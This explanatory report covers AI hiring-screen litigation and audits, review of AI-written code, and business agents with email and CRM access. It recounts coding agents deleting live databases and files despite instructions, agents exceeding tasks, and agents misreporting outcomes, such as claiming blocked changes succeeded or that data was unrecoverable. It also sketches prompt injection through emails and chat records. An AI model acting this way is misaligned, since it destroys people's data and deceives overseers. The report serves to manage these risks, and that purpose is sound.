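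Workday argued that it doesn't recommend anyone, so nobody could have been denied a recommendation. But one of its tools, Candidate Skills Match, compares an applicant's skills with the job posting and reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Judge Lin thought a low score might amount to a recommendation not to hire, according to *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit*, from Mealey's.

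Applicants had until 7 March 2026 to join the lawsuit, according to *Federal Court Authorizes Notice in Lawsuit Challenging AI Hiring Software* (2026), a notice from the plaintiffs' lawyers, Winston Cooks LLC. More than 15,000 applicants joined.

#### The order of 22 June 2026

In June 2026 Lin mostly rejected Workday's attempt to remove newer claims, the broadcaster CNA reported. She allowed claims under California law from people who live elsewhere and applied for jobs elsewhere, because Workday had allegedly run the screening from its California headquarters. According to the law firm Duane Morris, an agent can be directly liable under California law for its own conduct even if the employer it works for would not be liable.

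Lin also kept a claim that the software uses signs of illness, such as gaps in employment, to screen out disabled applicants. The plaintiff who brought it has asthma and has survived cancer. This part of the ruling is narrow because Workday had objected only that the plaintiff wasn't entitled to add the claim at that point, not that the allegations were insufficient. Lin dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants for a similar procedural reason.

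Workday denies all the claims. It says that its tools use only job qualifications, that it tests them for bias and that its customers make the hiring decisions.

#### The fight over group claims

In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify classes covering race, sex, age and disability. Their experts calculated that rejections exceeded the expected number by more than 18 standard deviations for Black applicants and more than 15 for women, according to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*.

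Those figures are on the same scale as z, so they show that chance is an unlikely explanation for the gap but don't measure its size. With a million applicants in each group and about 10% advancing, a gap of less than one percentage point would give 18 standard deviations. The court will also need the selection rates and evidence that the software caused the difference.

Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes the two filings Workday made in reply on 10 November. Workday opposes the classes, which it estimates could include millions of applicants, and wants the age collective broken up. Two companies built the three features in dispute, and each customer decides whether to switch them on. Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI ever scored most of the 15,000 people who joined. It also points out that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse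 age because the data did not include it.

Workday argues that its software can't have caused the harm if it made no difference to the results. In the plaintiffs' own declarations, applicants got rejections or silence both from the 112 employers that had switched on one of the features and from nearly 500 that had not. Comparing the two groups is useful, but people who join a lawsuit about rejections have mostly been rejected, so the declarations are a poor way to measure the difference, which Workday's customers have the data to measure properly.

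Lin will hear both requests on 9 March 2027. If she breaks up the collective, its members could still bring their own cases (Infobae, *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA*, 2026). No court has decided whether Workday's tools discriminate.

An employer remains responsible for its own hiring whether Workday or the plaintiffs are right. Workday says its customers make the decisions, which would mean that those customers have to defend them. If the plaintiffs are right, the supplier is liable as well.

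Two job applicants sued another supplier, Eightfold, in California in January 2026, claiming that its scores are consumer reports under the Fair Credit Reporting Act. If they are, applicants would be entitled to see the report and correct mistakes before an employer used it to reject them. An applicant making this claim also wouldn't need statistics about anyone else, which are the hardest part of Mobley's case. Eightfold has responded that its platform uses data that candidates share or customers provide.

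### The rules for employers

The US government has largely stopped pursuing cases about discriminatory effects, known as disparate impact. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that in April 2025 President Trump ordered the employment regulator, the EEOC, and the Justice Department to stop relying on disparate impact. The EEOC, which had supported Mobley earlier in the case, also deleted its guidance on hiring algorithms. But applicants can still sue, because Congress wrote disparate impact into the main employment discrimination law in 1991. The CFPB's argument for removing it from its credit rules therefore doesn't apply to hiring.

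New York City has the most specific rule on testing, Local Law 144. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates must have an independent auditor check it for bias every year, must publish a summary of the audit and must tell candidates about the tool in advance. The auditor calculates selection-rate ratios by sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two. The law doesn't require a test for age or disability, and it sets no minimum ratio. It covers only tools that largely replace or outweigh human judgement, so employers can decide that theirs are exempt.

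Many seem to have done so. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) checked 391 employers and found published audits at only 18. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026), but the city has rarely looked for violations. A New York State Comptroller audit published in December 2025 found that the responsible city agency had reviewed 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance. The state's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

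Since January 2026, Illinois has banned employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect in hiring and from using postcodes as a proxy for a protected group. Employers must also tell applicants that they use AI. An older state law requires an applicant's consent before AI analyses a video interview.

California's employment rules, which are separate from the privacy rules that start in 2027, apply the state's discrimination law to automated tools. A company's bias tests, or the lack of them, can be evidence in a discrimination case. Employers may have to offer an alternative to a test that measures something like reaction time. A Connecticut law that took effect in October 2026 goes further and bars employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims, according to Mills.

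For the EU, the European Commission's draft guidelines sort recruitment tools as follows.

| What the tool does | High-risk under the draft? |
|---|---|
| Targets job adverts at people by profiling them | Yes |
| Places adverts by the content of a website | No |
| Searches social media and CV databases for candidates | Yes |
| Decides which qualifications a job needs | Yes |
| Writes a job description from qualifications a recruiter has set | No |
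| Scores or ranks CVs, even if recruiters can override it | Yes |
| Scores written or spoken answers | Yes |
| Turns background checks into a risk score | Yes |
| Confirms a professional licence in an official register | No |
| Organises CVs in a database that recruiters search | No |
| Schedules interviews or acknowledges applications | No |
| Looks for bias in anonymised past decisions | No |

An AI tool filters applicants if its output affects who reaches the next stage. A skills profile that helps decide the shortlist counts as filtering, but sorting degrees into standard categories is preparatory work.

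The exemption for CV databases is the weakest in the table. If the software fails to record an applicant's refrigeration certificate, a recruiter searching for that certificate won't find the applicant, whereas a low score from a ranking tool can at least be checked. The example company therefore puts its CV database through the same tests as its ranking tool, although the draft doesn't require it.

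### Reviewing a hiring screen

#### Check it against the job

The company starts with its technicians' daily work, such as reading wiring diagrams, lifting equipment and explaining faults to customers. It must remove any question or score that doesn't relate to this work, including any based on two years' parental leave.

Two service managers read all 80 applications for an old vacancy, without seeing the tool's scores, and agree on the 20 people they would interview. If the tool's top 20 includes 13 of them, it does much better than a random choice, which would include about five. Reading the seven applications it missed will show whether they have something in common. At ten minutes per application, the managers spend about 27 hours between them.

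It is also worth comparing scores with the later performance of people the company hired, although this leaves out everyone the tool rejected, as with refused borrowers. Before using past hiring decisions as the standard, the company should check them for bias.

#### Test every stage

The quarterly comparison of selection rates covers every stage and, where sample sizes allow, combined groups, and it reports both the ratio and z. The company collects data on sex, ethnicity and age on a voluntary form separate from the application, as local law permits, and recruiters never see the answers. Without such data, nobody can test for a gap, as the lack of age data in the Workday case shows.

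If a language model does the screening, the company also repeats the name test it runs on credit memos, using 200 old applications. It then gives the model the same applications in a different order, and compares human-written CVs with AI-written versions containing the same facts. If any of these changes moves many people into or out of the top 20, the ranking isn't fit to use.

#### Read the applications it rejected

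The screen is under full review, so a recruiter checks every proposed rejection before the email goes out. If 1,450 of the 8,000 applicants advance, there are 6,550 rejections to check. At four minutes each, this takes about 437 hours a year and costs €17,500. The technician ranking leaves about 300 of its 400 applicants unread, and checking them takes only 20 hours.

In four minutes, a recruiter can notice that the tool counted parental leave as missing experience, but recruiters will still miss some errors. A second person therefore re-reads 300 randomly chosen rejected applications a year, mixed with some that advanced. If this person finds 15 applicants (5%) who should have advanced, the company has probably wrongly rejected about 330 people over the year, with a 95% range of roughly 200 to 530. It invites the 15 to apply again and looks for the cause of each error.

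#### Offer another way through, and an appeal

The company tells applicants in advance what each assessment or AI interview measures, how long it takes and how to ask for a different format. Requests go to someone outside the hiring team, so the recruiter doesn't learn of a disability from them. The alternative must lead to the same next stage and be arranged quickly, because an applicant who waits three weeks for an untimed test can lose the job to people who didn't need one.

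Appeals also need to be quick because they are of little use once someone else has the job. The rejection email explains that software helped to rank the applications and gives applicants a week to ask for a new reading. The company doesn't make a final offer until it has dealt with any appeals. If 2% of the 6,550 rejected applicants appeal and each new reading takes 20 minutes, the appeals would take about 44 hours a year.

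#### Get the data into the contract

The contract for a hiring screen should give the company every applicant's score at every stage, including those of rejected applicants, in addition to the logs and exports that every full-review use needs. It should also require a record of which features were turned on for each vacancy. Workday's dispute over whether its AI scored 15,000 people at all shows why this record can matter.

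Duane Morris advises employers to check their supplier contracts for audit rights and for who pays if a claim succeeds. The right to test the tool matters more, because compensation from the supplier won't get a rejected applicant an interview. A supplier's own bias audit doesn't replace this right, since it may combine data on applicants to many employers. If a supplier won't allow testing, the company can still use the software to schedule interviews, but should rank applicants some other way.

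## AI-written code that reaches production

Suppose a manager at the example company asks for a web page where customers can download their invoices. A developer passes the request to a coding agent, which produces a working page in ten minutes. But anyone who changes the number at the end of the page's address can read another customer's invoice. Nobody told the agent that customers should see only their own invoices, and it didn't add a check.

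### From request to live service

Code normally passes through five stages before customers use it: writing, testing, review, merging and release. AI can weaken the check at each one.

When an agent writes the invoice page, the developer never has to decide how the page finds an invoice. Making that decision while writing the page by hand might have reminded them to check who is asking for the invoice.

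Automated tests then run the code and compare the results with the expected ones. If the agent also writes the tests, they probably have the same gap as the code. They check that customer 17 can open her own invoice, but not that she can't open customer 18's.

Next, the developer opens a pull request, a proposal to add the change to the main code, and a colleague reviews it. If AI wrote the code, the colleague may be the first person to read it. A colleague with 15 other requests waiting may approve it because the tests passed, which is another case of automation bias. Some companies let an AI reviewer approve the change, or let software merge it. After release, nothing looks wrong, because every honest customer gets the right invoice.

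A coding agent can also cause harm with code that nobody releases. It runs commands as it works, for example to start a program or delete temporary files. If a command reaches live data, it takes effect at once, without any test or review. Better review would catch the flaw in the invoice page, but preventing a deletion would need a separate safeguard, such as removing the agent's access to live data.

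### How much code AI now writes

Estimates of how much code AI writes vary widely because they measure different things. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) trained software to recognise AI-written Python in more than 30 million changes on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. They estimate that AI writes 29% of Python functions in the US. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined the public code of 224 organisations that work on AI and found traces of AI in 17% of pull requests by the end of the study period. That figure is a minimum because developers can paste in a chatbot's code without leaving a trace.

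The share can be much higher at companies that encourage AI use. Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that AI generated 70% to 90% of its code, though it sells the tool that does this. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, an independent study by He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), reports that a software company that doesn't sell coding tools labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored by April 2026, up from almost none two years earlier.

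AI tools increase the amount of code developers write more than the amount of software they release. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. Autocomplete raised their coding activity by 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the total increase to 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%. According to MIT Sloan, these developers started only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases. In four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately, but total app use didn't rise.

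Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the steps people still do. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, so if AI work became 10% cheaper relative to human work, developers would use only about 2.5% more AI per hour of human work. Review is one of the human steps, so a company that speeds up code writing puts more pressure on its reviewers.

### What happened to review at one company

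He et al. had access to the company's internal records, which cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026, active developers were opening an average of 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025.

Part of this increase may have other causes, because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it. For their main estimate, the researchers compare each developer with colleagues in the same months and put the gain at about 1.46 times. They consider the company an unusually favourable case, with unlimited AI budgets and many new projects.

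Total pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times. The company handled the difference mostly with AI reviewers.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

About half of all pull requests got a human approval with no comment, both before and after. These percentages understate the change because the total number of pull requests tripled. For every 100 pull requests before, there are now about 310, and the number with no human review has grown ninefold, from 11 to about 99.

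The public projects show a smaller effect. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests without traces of AI, and the rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for pull requests with such traces. The gap disappears when each contributor counts equally, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*. This suggests that a few very active contributors account for the gap, so a company should check review rates for each person as well as overall.

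Merge speed is a poor guide to how carefully people review code. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests merged faster on average than people's, although those from four of the five agents drew more comments. At the company He and colleagues studied, AI-authored pull requests took about 20% longer to get from first human review to merge than the same person's other pull requests that month.

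### Why a flat revert rate doesn't prove quality

At the company He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests that were reverts (changes that undo an earlier one, usually because it broke something) declined slightly, and the share that merged fell only from 91% to 85%. Developers were also no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after merging AI-authored code. This is fair evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but it can't show that quality held up.

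Developers revert a faulty change only if they notice the fault. Suppose the example company makes 5,000 changes a year and reverts 2% of them, while another 1%, or 50, contain security flaws that nobody has found. If AI doubles the number of changes to 10,000 and raises the share with hidden flaws to 3%, the revert rate can stay at 2% while the number of changes with hidden flaws rises from 50 to 300.

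Developers can also have more faults to deal with even when the revert rate is steady. In the study, reverts per developer rose to 1.4 times the earlier level, while all pull requests rose to 1.8 times. Revert counts miss some faults, because developers often repair a fault with a new change instead of reverting the old one.

The merge rate is even weaker evidence, because the company changed its review process during the study. If reviewers become more lenient, the rate can stay high while more faulty code is merged. He and colleagues add that developers may have used AI for safer changes, and that neither measure captures outages or code that is hard to maintain.

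### How secure the code is

*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested coding agents on adding 186 features to open-source Python projects. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 450 tasks in seven programming languages. Both teams started from real security flaws, removed the flawed code and asked an agent to write a replacement from a description that didn't mention security. They then ran separate tests to check whether the new code worked and whether it was secure.

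| Task set | Agent's model | Works | Works and is secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, 186 tasks | Claude 4 Sonnet (2025) | 57% | 11.8% |
| Wu and colleagues, 450 tasks | Six models from 2026, range | 73.6% to 91.3% | 16.4% to 25.1% |
| Same 450 tasks | GPT-5.6-Sol (2026) | 89.1% | 24.7% |
| Same 450 tasks, with a security reminder | GPT-5.6-Sol (2026) | 87.6% | 46.2% |

The two sets of tasks differ, so the table doesn't measure progress between 2025 and 2026. It also doesn't mean that three-quarters of all AI-written code is insecure, because the researchers chose tasks in which security is easy to get wrong. And it doesn't show that people write more secure code, since every task comes from a flaw in existing software. Most of the team behind the 2026 test work for Alibaba, whose Qwen model helped to write the tasks and finished in the middle of the six models tested.

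In one of the 2026 tasks, code passed its tests but was still dangerous. Kimi-K3 had to write code that imports an archive of files. It wrote 27 checks of its own, expanded them to 33 and fixed a fault they revealed. The finished code passed all 14 of the researchers' functional tests but failed all four security tests. It read uploaded files in a way that let a file's contents determine what kinds of object the program created, which is a well-known security vulnerability. Two other models used a safe version of the same file reader.

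The models did best on flaws that careful programming prevents, such as writing past the end of a block of memory. They produced working, secure code in 34% of those attempts. The rate was 18% for access control, the kind of check missing from the invoice page, and under 1% for tasks where the code had to withhold sensitive information. In these cases the correct behaviour depends on the company's rules about who may see what, which the agent can't work out from the code.

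A one-sentence reminder to write secure code raised the share of secure code by 15 to 21 percentage points for three of the four models that Wu and colleagues retested, but by only one point for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The company should put such a reminder in every agent's standing instructions, though most tasks still produced insecure code even with it. Zhao and colleagues tried more detailed warnings, either having agents identify the likely weakness first or telling them what it was. Security improved, but the share of working solutions fell by seven points.

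Sometimes an agent warns about a security risk without fixing it. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) examined 434 runs that produced a known flaw. In 90 of them, the agent recognised the risk, and often added a warning or comment instead of fixing the code. Reviewers should therefore read the agent's closing message and search its comments for warnings before they read the code.

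### Three deletions by coding agents

#### PocketOS, April 2026

In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, PocketOS founder Jer Crane described the loss of his company's database a day after it happened. According to Crane, an AI agent was doing a routine task in staging, a practice copy of the service, when a login failed. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume. In an unrelated file, it found an access key that someone had created to manage web addresses, and used it to delete the live database in nine seconds. The most recent backup Crane could use was three months old, so his staff rebuilt bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

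Writing for the cloud provider Railway, Abdelwahab confirms in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the key gave access to the whole account and that the deletion took effect immediately. Someone who deleted the same volume through Railway's website would have had 48 hours to undo it. Railway later recovered the data from its own systems, and now applies the 48-hour delay to commands from software too.

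Crane says Railway's keys couldn't be limited, while Abdelwahab says narrower ones existed but the website didn't make the choice clear. Crane is the only source for what the agent was asked to do and why it chose to delete something. He published a "confession" that the agent wrote afterwards, but such an explanation isn't evidence of what caused the deletion. He also says the agent's instructions prohibited destructive commands, so a written rule was no substitute for a limited key, a delay before deletion and a backup stored elsewhere.

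#### A developer's files, September 2026

The second case rests almost entirely on one developer's Reddit post, since deleted. He had asked Claude Code to repair software for analysing stock options, to work on copies and to leave the original files alone. One copy contained 614 junctions, which are Windows folders that look ordinary but point to another location, in this case the live files. According to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, a clean-up script followed the junctions and deleted about 55,550 files, of which about 7,300 were intended for deletion and 48,218 were live.

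The deletion took 103 seconds and also destroyed the project's version history, which was on the same computer. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports that the developer admitted he hadn't been using GitHub properly. A copy on another machine would have saved most of the work, and a sandbox, which stops the agent from writing outside a closed area, would have prevented the loss.

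Nobody has independently confirmed the post, but OpenAI has acknowledged similar accidents. Its employee Thibault Sottiaux said the company had investigated a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files (quoted in Willison, 2026). Most involved users who had given the agent full access without a sandbox. The model tried to set up a temporary folder and deleted the user's home folder by mistake.

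#### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software founders, was building an application with Replit's agent when it deleted his live database. Lemkin posted that he had told the agent not to change any code without permission, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025). Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable.

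The agent told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the database, but Fortune (2025) reports that he tried anyway and got the data back. After an accident, staff should therefore follow a written recovery plan instead of asking the agent what is possible. Replit had not separated the development database from the live one, a safeguard it began to introduce that weekend. A ban on changes also needs technical enforcement, such as removing the agent's write access.

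### Reviewing and releasing a change

#### Mark the sensitive paths

The example company lists the parts of its code where a mistake could do the most harm: login, payments, permissions, data migrations (scripts that reorganise stored data) and infrastructure (code that creates and deletes servers and databases). It also lists its credit rules, because a small change to a matching rule attached the wrong credit report to the baker's application.

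The code repository can require a named specialist to approve any change to these files. But a list of files would miss the invoice page, which is new and could be in an ordinary folder. The company therefore also treats a change as sensitive if it shows customer data in a new place or alters the list itself, the release process or existing tests.

#### Separate the author from the approver

The developer who instructs the agent counts as the author and can't approve the resulting code. The agent's account can't approve it either, nor can a second agent that the same developer started. If anyone changes the code after approval, the approval lapses.

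For a sensitive change, the approver writes down the worst thing the change could do and how the code prevents it. For the invoice page, the approver might write, "It could show a customer someone else's invoice. The ownership check in line 40 prevents this." If the approver can't find such a check, the code has a flaw that needs fixing.

#### Test independently

Someone other than the code's author writes the security tests based on the request, before seeing the code. The tests check for things that must never happen, such as customer 17 opening customer 18's invoice. A different AI model can draft them if a person checks that they reflect the company's rules. The agent that writes the code can run the tests but can't change them, because weakening a test is an easy way to pass it.

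#### Release in stages and rehearse the way back

A staged release gives the new version to a small share of customers first. Suppose a fault blocks one login in 200, and the company has 1,000 logins a day. If 5% of customers get the new version, they log in about 50 times a day, and the chance that even one of them meets the fault on the first day is:

1 − 0.995^50 = 22%

After a week and 350 logins, the chance is 83%. The company therefore keeps sensitive changes at 5% for a week and other changes there for a day. Releasing changes in stages limits the harm from visible faults, but it wouldn't expose the invoice flaw, because honest customers never trigger it.

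Before a sensitive release, staff practise rolling back to the previous version and time it. A rollback restores the old code but not data that the new code has deleted, so a migration that replaces a customer table should create the new table and leave the old one in place. Someone can delete the old table a month later, under a separate approval.

#### Keep live passwords and backups out of reach

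The agent works in a sandbox with invented customer data. Only the release system has the keys to the live service, and it runs only approved code. The company also searches developers' computers and project files for forgotten keys, since one such key was enough to cause the PocketOS incident. These measures apply the principle of least privilege, and they also limit the damage if a malicious web page tricks the agent through prompt injection.

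Backups belong in a separate account with its own login and a delay before any deletion. Every quarter, someone restores one to a spare server and checks that the newest records are there.

Sometimes a developer has to correct live data directly. A person then runs a reviewed script that first counts the records it would change. If the developer expects 7,300 and the count is 55,550, the developer sees the discrepancy before any records change.

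### What the review costs

Of the example company's 5,000 changes a year, 600 are sensitive. A sensitive change takes 45 minutes to review and any other takes ten:

600 × 45 minutes = 450 hours

4,400 × 10 minutes = about 733 hours

The total is about 1,183 hours a year, or 4.7 hours per working day. At €40 an hour, this costs about €47,000, and experienced developers may well cost more. Spending 45 minutes on every change would take 3,750 hours.

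If the number of changes grew 2.09 times with the same mix, review would take about 2,470 hours, or nearly ten hours a day. A company that sets a target for more code should first make that time available, or reviewers will read less of the code.

The size of pull requests matters as much as their number. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. A reviewer with ten minutes has about ten seconds a line for 61 lines, but one second a line for 600. When an ordinary change exceeds 200 lines, the example company either asks the author to split it or gives the reviewer more time.

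### Can tests and AI reviewers replace reading?

If people are the bottleneck, a company could save a lot by relying on strong tests and AI reviewers to approve code instead of having people read every line. The best-known case in favour is Bun, a program that runs JavaScript. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, used AI to translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust.

Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, excluding comments, and Sumner thought a small team would need a year to rewrite it, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*. At ten seconds a line, one person would need almost 1,500 hours just to read it. Sumner spent about three hours preparing with the AI before it wrote any code. According to Willison, Sumner also used trial runs and adversarial review, in which AI reviewers try to find faults in the work.

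On 9 May 2026, the Rust version of Bun passed 99.8% of Bun's existing tests. The devtake article *Jarred Sumner rewrote 960,000 lines of Bun from Zig to Rust* reports that Sumner still said he would very probably throw it away. By 17 June, it was running inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Sumner wrote that startup was 10% faster on Linux and that otherwise "barely anyone noticed". Willison found evidence of the Rust version in his own copy of Claude Code.

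The result is impressive, but Sumner has a stake in it. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026), he discloses that Anthropic owns Bun, that he works there and that he used a pre-release Anthropic model. "Barely anyone noticed" also has the same weakness as a flat revert rate, because users don't notice a security hole until someone exploits it.

Bun was also an unusually good candidate for AI translation. The old program already defined the right behaviour, so anyone could run both versions on the same input and compare the results. The tests predated the AI's code, and Rust's checks reject many memory errors before a program runs. None of this would have helped with the invoice page, because it had no old version to compare with and the agent that missed the ownership check also wrote its tests. A faithful translation also preserves any access flaws in the original.

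AI reviewers are easier to justify as an addition to human review than as a replacement for it. In the 2026 security test, the best of the six models solved 25% of the tasks securely, and 44% of the tasks were solved securely by at least one model. A second model might therefore catch flaws that the first one leaves in, so the reviewing model should differ from the one that wrote the code. But a company would reach 44% only if it could always pick the secure version, and no model solved the other 56% securely.

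Tests and AI review can replace line-by-line reading if the company has an independent way to tell right results from wrong ones, the code's author can't alter the tests, and faults would show quickly and could be undone. The change must also stay off the sensitive paths. If the example company translates the program that produces its monthly sales reports into another programming language, it can run three years of data through both versions and investigate every difference. A person still approves the release, but reads the comparison instead of the code.

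If 1,000 of the 4,400 ordinary changes met these conditions and the approver needed two minutes for each instead of ten, the company would save about 133 hours a year. It could use that time to review the 600 sensitive changes, which would then get about 58 minutes each.

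## Agents with access to customer records, invoicing and email

A customer emails the example company because it has billed her twice for one €120 service visit. The company's agent reads her email, finds her record in the CRM, compares the two invoices, issues a credit note for the duplicate and sends her a reply. This takes the agent about one minute, compared with perhaps 15 for a clerk, and nobody at the company has to read the email.

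The language model inside the agent only produces text. It receives the company's instructions, the customer's email and a list of tools, such as "find customer" and "create credit note". It then writes a plan and a request to use one of the tools. Ordinary software carries out the request, adds the result to the text and runs the model again, until the model writes a final message instead of another request. Each tool call runs under an account in the CRM, the invoicing system or the mail server, and that account's permissions determine what the agent can do. An agent whose account has permission to delete customer records can delete them even if its instructions forbid it.

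### Why the combination is riskier than its parts

Email brings in text from outsiders, customer records contain private data, and email and invoicing can send data and money out of the company. An agent that reads incoming email but can't open customer records or send anything might write a misleading summary, but it could do little other harm. An agent that drafts sales reports from customer records handles private data, but the reports stay inside the company. If one agent can read incoming email, open customer records and send replies, anyone who knows the company's email address can send text to software that can look up other customers and write back.

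For each task, the company should try to remove the agent's exposure to outside text, its access to private data or its ability to send data out. For example, an agent that answers billing questions could be allowed to open only the sender's record, so it can't leak anyone else's data. An agent that chases overdue invoices could read the ledger and send standard reminders, while a person opens the replies.

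### Honest errors, prompt injection and actions beyond the task

An agent makes an honest error when it tries to do what the company wants but gets it wrong, for example by crediting the wrong customer when two are called Keller. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) describes an agent that processed the same $15.50 purchase twice. It used the right tools in the right order and gave the customer a correct reply. The only sign of the mistake was her loyalty balance, which was 310 points instead of 155.

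Prompt injection differs from other failures because someone causes it deliberately. The model receives the company's instructions, the customer's message and the company's records as one stream of text, and it can't reliably distinguish the company's instructions from text in a stranger's email. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, point out that a company can't screen ordinary language as strictly as data with a fixed format, such as an account number. A customer's false claim that a manager has approved a discount can work just as well as an injected order.

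An agent can also go beyond its task when no outsider is involved. *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026) cites the case of a user who asked a coding agent to close one cryptocurrency position. According to his report on GitHub, the agent also moved about 1,446 units of a dollar-linked currency, nearly his whole balance, to another of his trading accounts. The PocketOS deletion was the same kind of failure.

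These failures need different remedies. Testing on old cases reduces ordinary mistakes but does much less against prompt injection, because an attacker can keep trying new wording until something works. Narrow permissions are the most effective way to contain an agent that exceeds its task, and they also limit what an attacker can get out of it.

### How small errors add up

If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and a task has ten steps, the chance that every step is right is:

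0.99^10 = 90%

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a 20-step task correctly about 82% of the time. If each step is 95% reliable, it will complete a ten-step task correctly only about 60% of the time. These figures assume that errors are independent and that any one of them spoils the task. In practice, agents sometimes correct their own mistakes, and a single misunderstanding can ruin every step that follows.

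In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim. The tasks needed about six actions on average. The best model, Claude Opus 5, completed 66.5% of them on a single try, which would correspond to about 93.5% reliability per action.

Each model attempted every task 20 times. Opus 5 scored 66.5% on a single try and succeeded all 20 times on 47.5% of tasks. If it had the same 66.5% chance on every task, it would have succeeded all 20 times on only about one task in 3,500, so its failures were concentrated in about half the tasks. Kimi-K3 scored 57.4% on a single try but succeeded all 20 times on only 17.6% of tasks, so a model with a similar single-try score can be far less consistent.

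The example company can use the same method on a copy of its systems. It runs each type of request 20 times and considers letting the agent work alone only on the types it handles successfully every time. This is a minimum requirement, because even after 20 successes in 20 runs, the error rate could plausibly be as high as about 14%.

### What tests on business tasks show

*CRMArena-Pro* (Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues, May 2025), the best-known early test, gave agents simulated Salesforce records and tasks such as routing a support case or spotting an invalid quote. The best model succeeded on about 58% of tasks when the request contained everything it needed, and about 35% when it had to ask for missing details. The researchers read 20 of that model's failed conversations and found that it had not collected all the necessary information in nine of them.

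Several groups have since tested newer models. *Claw-Eval-Live* (2026) covers workflows based on real work, and Artificial Analysis (2026) tested models on multi-step tasks in areas such as HR, IT support and customer service.

| Test | Best model | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, May 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58%, or 35% if it had to ask for details |
| *Claw-Eval-Live*, April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 66.7% |
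| Artificial Analysis, July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 51% |
| Li and colleagues, August 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% |
| Banerjee and colleagues, October 2026 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 83.6% |

The table shows that a supplier can choose a test on which its agent looks good. It doesn't show how fast agents are improving, because each row uses different tasks. Scores can also differ widely between areas and systems within one test. The 16 systems that Banerjee and colleagues tested averaged 56% on customer support, the hardest area and the one closest to what the example company's agent does. The best score in that area was 68%.

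A polite reply is poor evidence that the agent did the work. Banerjee and colleagues found that grading four of the systems on their replies alone overstated the success rate by about 11 percentage points. On tasks with explicit prohibitions, the systems took or attempted a forbidden action in about 9% of trials and completed the whole task correctly in only 67%.

#### Traps in ordinary requests

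In *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon*, Sadon, Gruenbaum and colleagues (2026) looked for misconduct as well as failure. They gave 19 current models 41 ordinary business requests, each containing something that could lead an agent to misbehave, and ran every request three times. A gateway between the agent and the simulated systems recorded and blocked each attempted change. Of the 2,304 runs that produced an answer, 40% contained a violation. The four best models had violations in 22% to 24% of their runs.

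The most common violation was a false claim, which occurred in 290 runs. Typically, the gateway blocked a change and returned a message that nothing had happened, but the agent told the customer that the change was done. An invoicing agent that did this would tell a customer she had received a credit when she had not. The company should therefore send such confirmations only after the invoicing system reports success, and take the amount from the system's record.

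In 266 runs, agents followed false or manipulative text in the company's own records. One request was for the status of a support ticket. The ticket was solved, but messages in two chat channels claimed someone had reopened it, and 16 of the 19 models relied on the messages. This matters for invoicing because any employee, and sometimes a customer, can write in a chat channel or a ticket.

Agents also sent sensitive data to the wrong people in 249 runs. Huang and colleagues had found in 2025 that every model they tested refused fewer than 3% of requests for information it should have withheld. An explicit confidentiality instruction raised GPT-4o's refusal rate on single requests from 0% to 34%, but lowered its success rate on customer-facing tasks from 12.2% to 9.5%.

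The 40% figure can't be applied to an ordinary working day, because every request contained a trap or served as a control for one. The agents' standard instructions also didn't mention safety, an omission a careful company would correct. Eon, whose product the test runs on, has an interest in showing that companies need such tests. The count depends partly on judgement. After seeing initial results, the researchers added rules that raised Claude Opus 5.5's rate from 17% to 22%.

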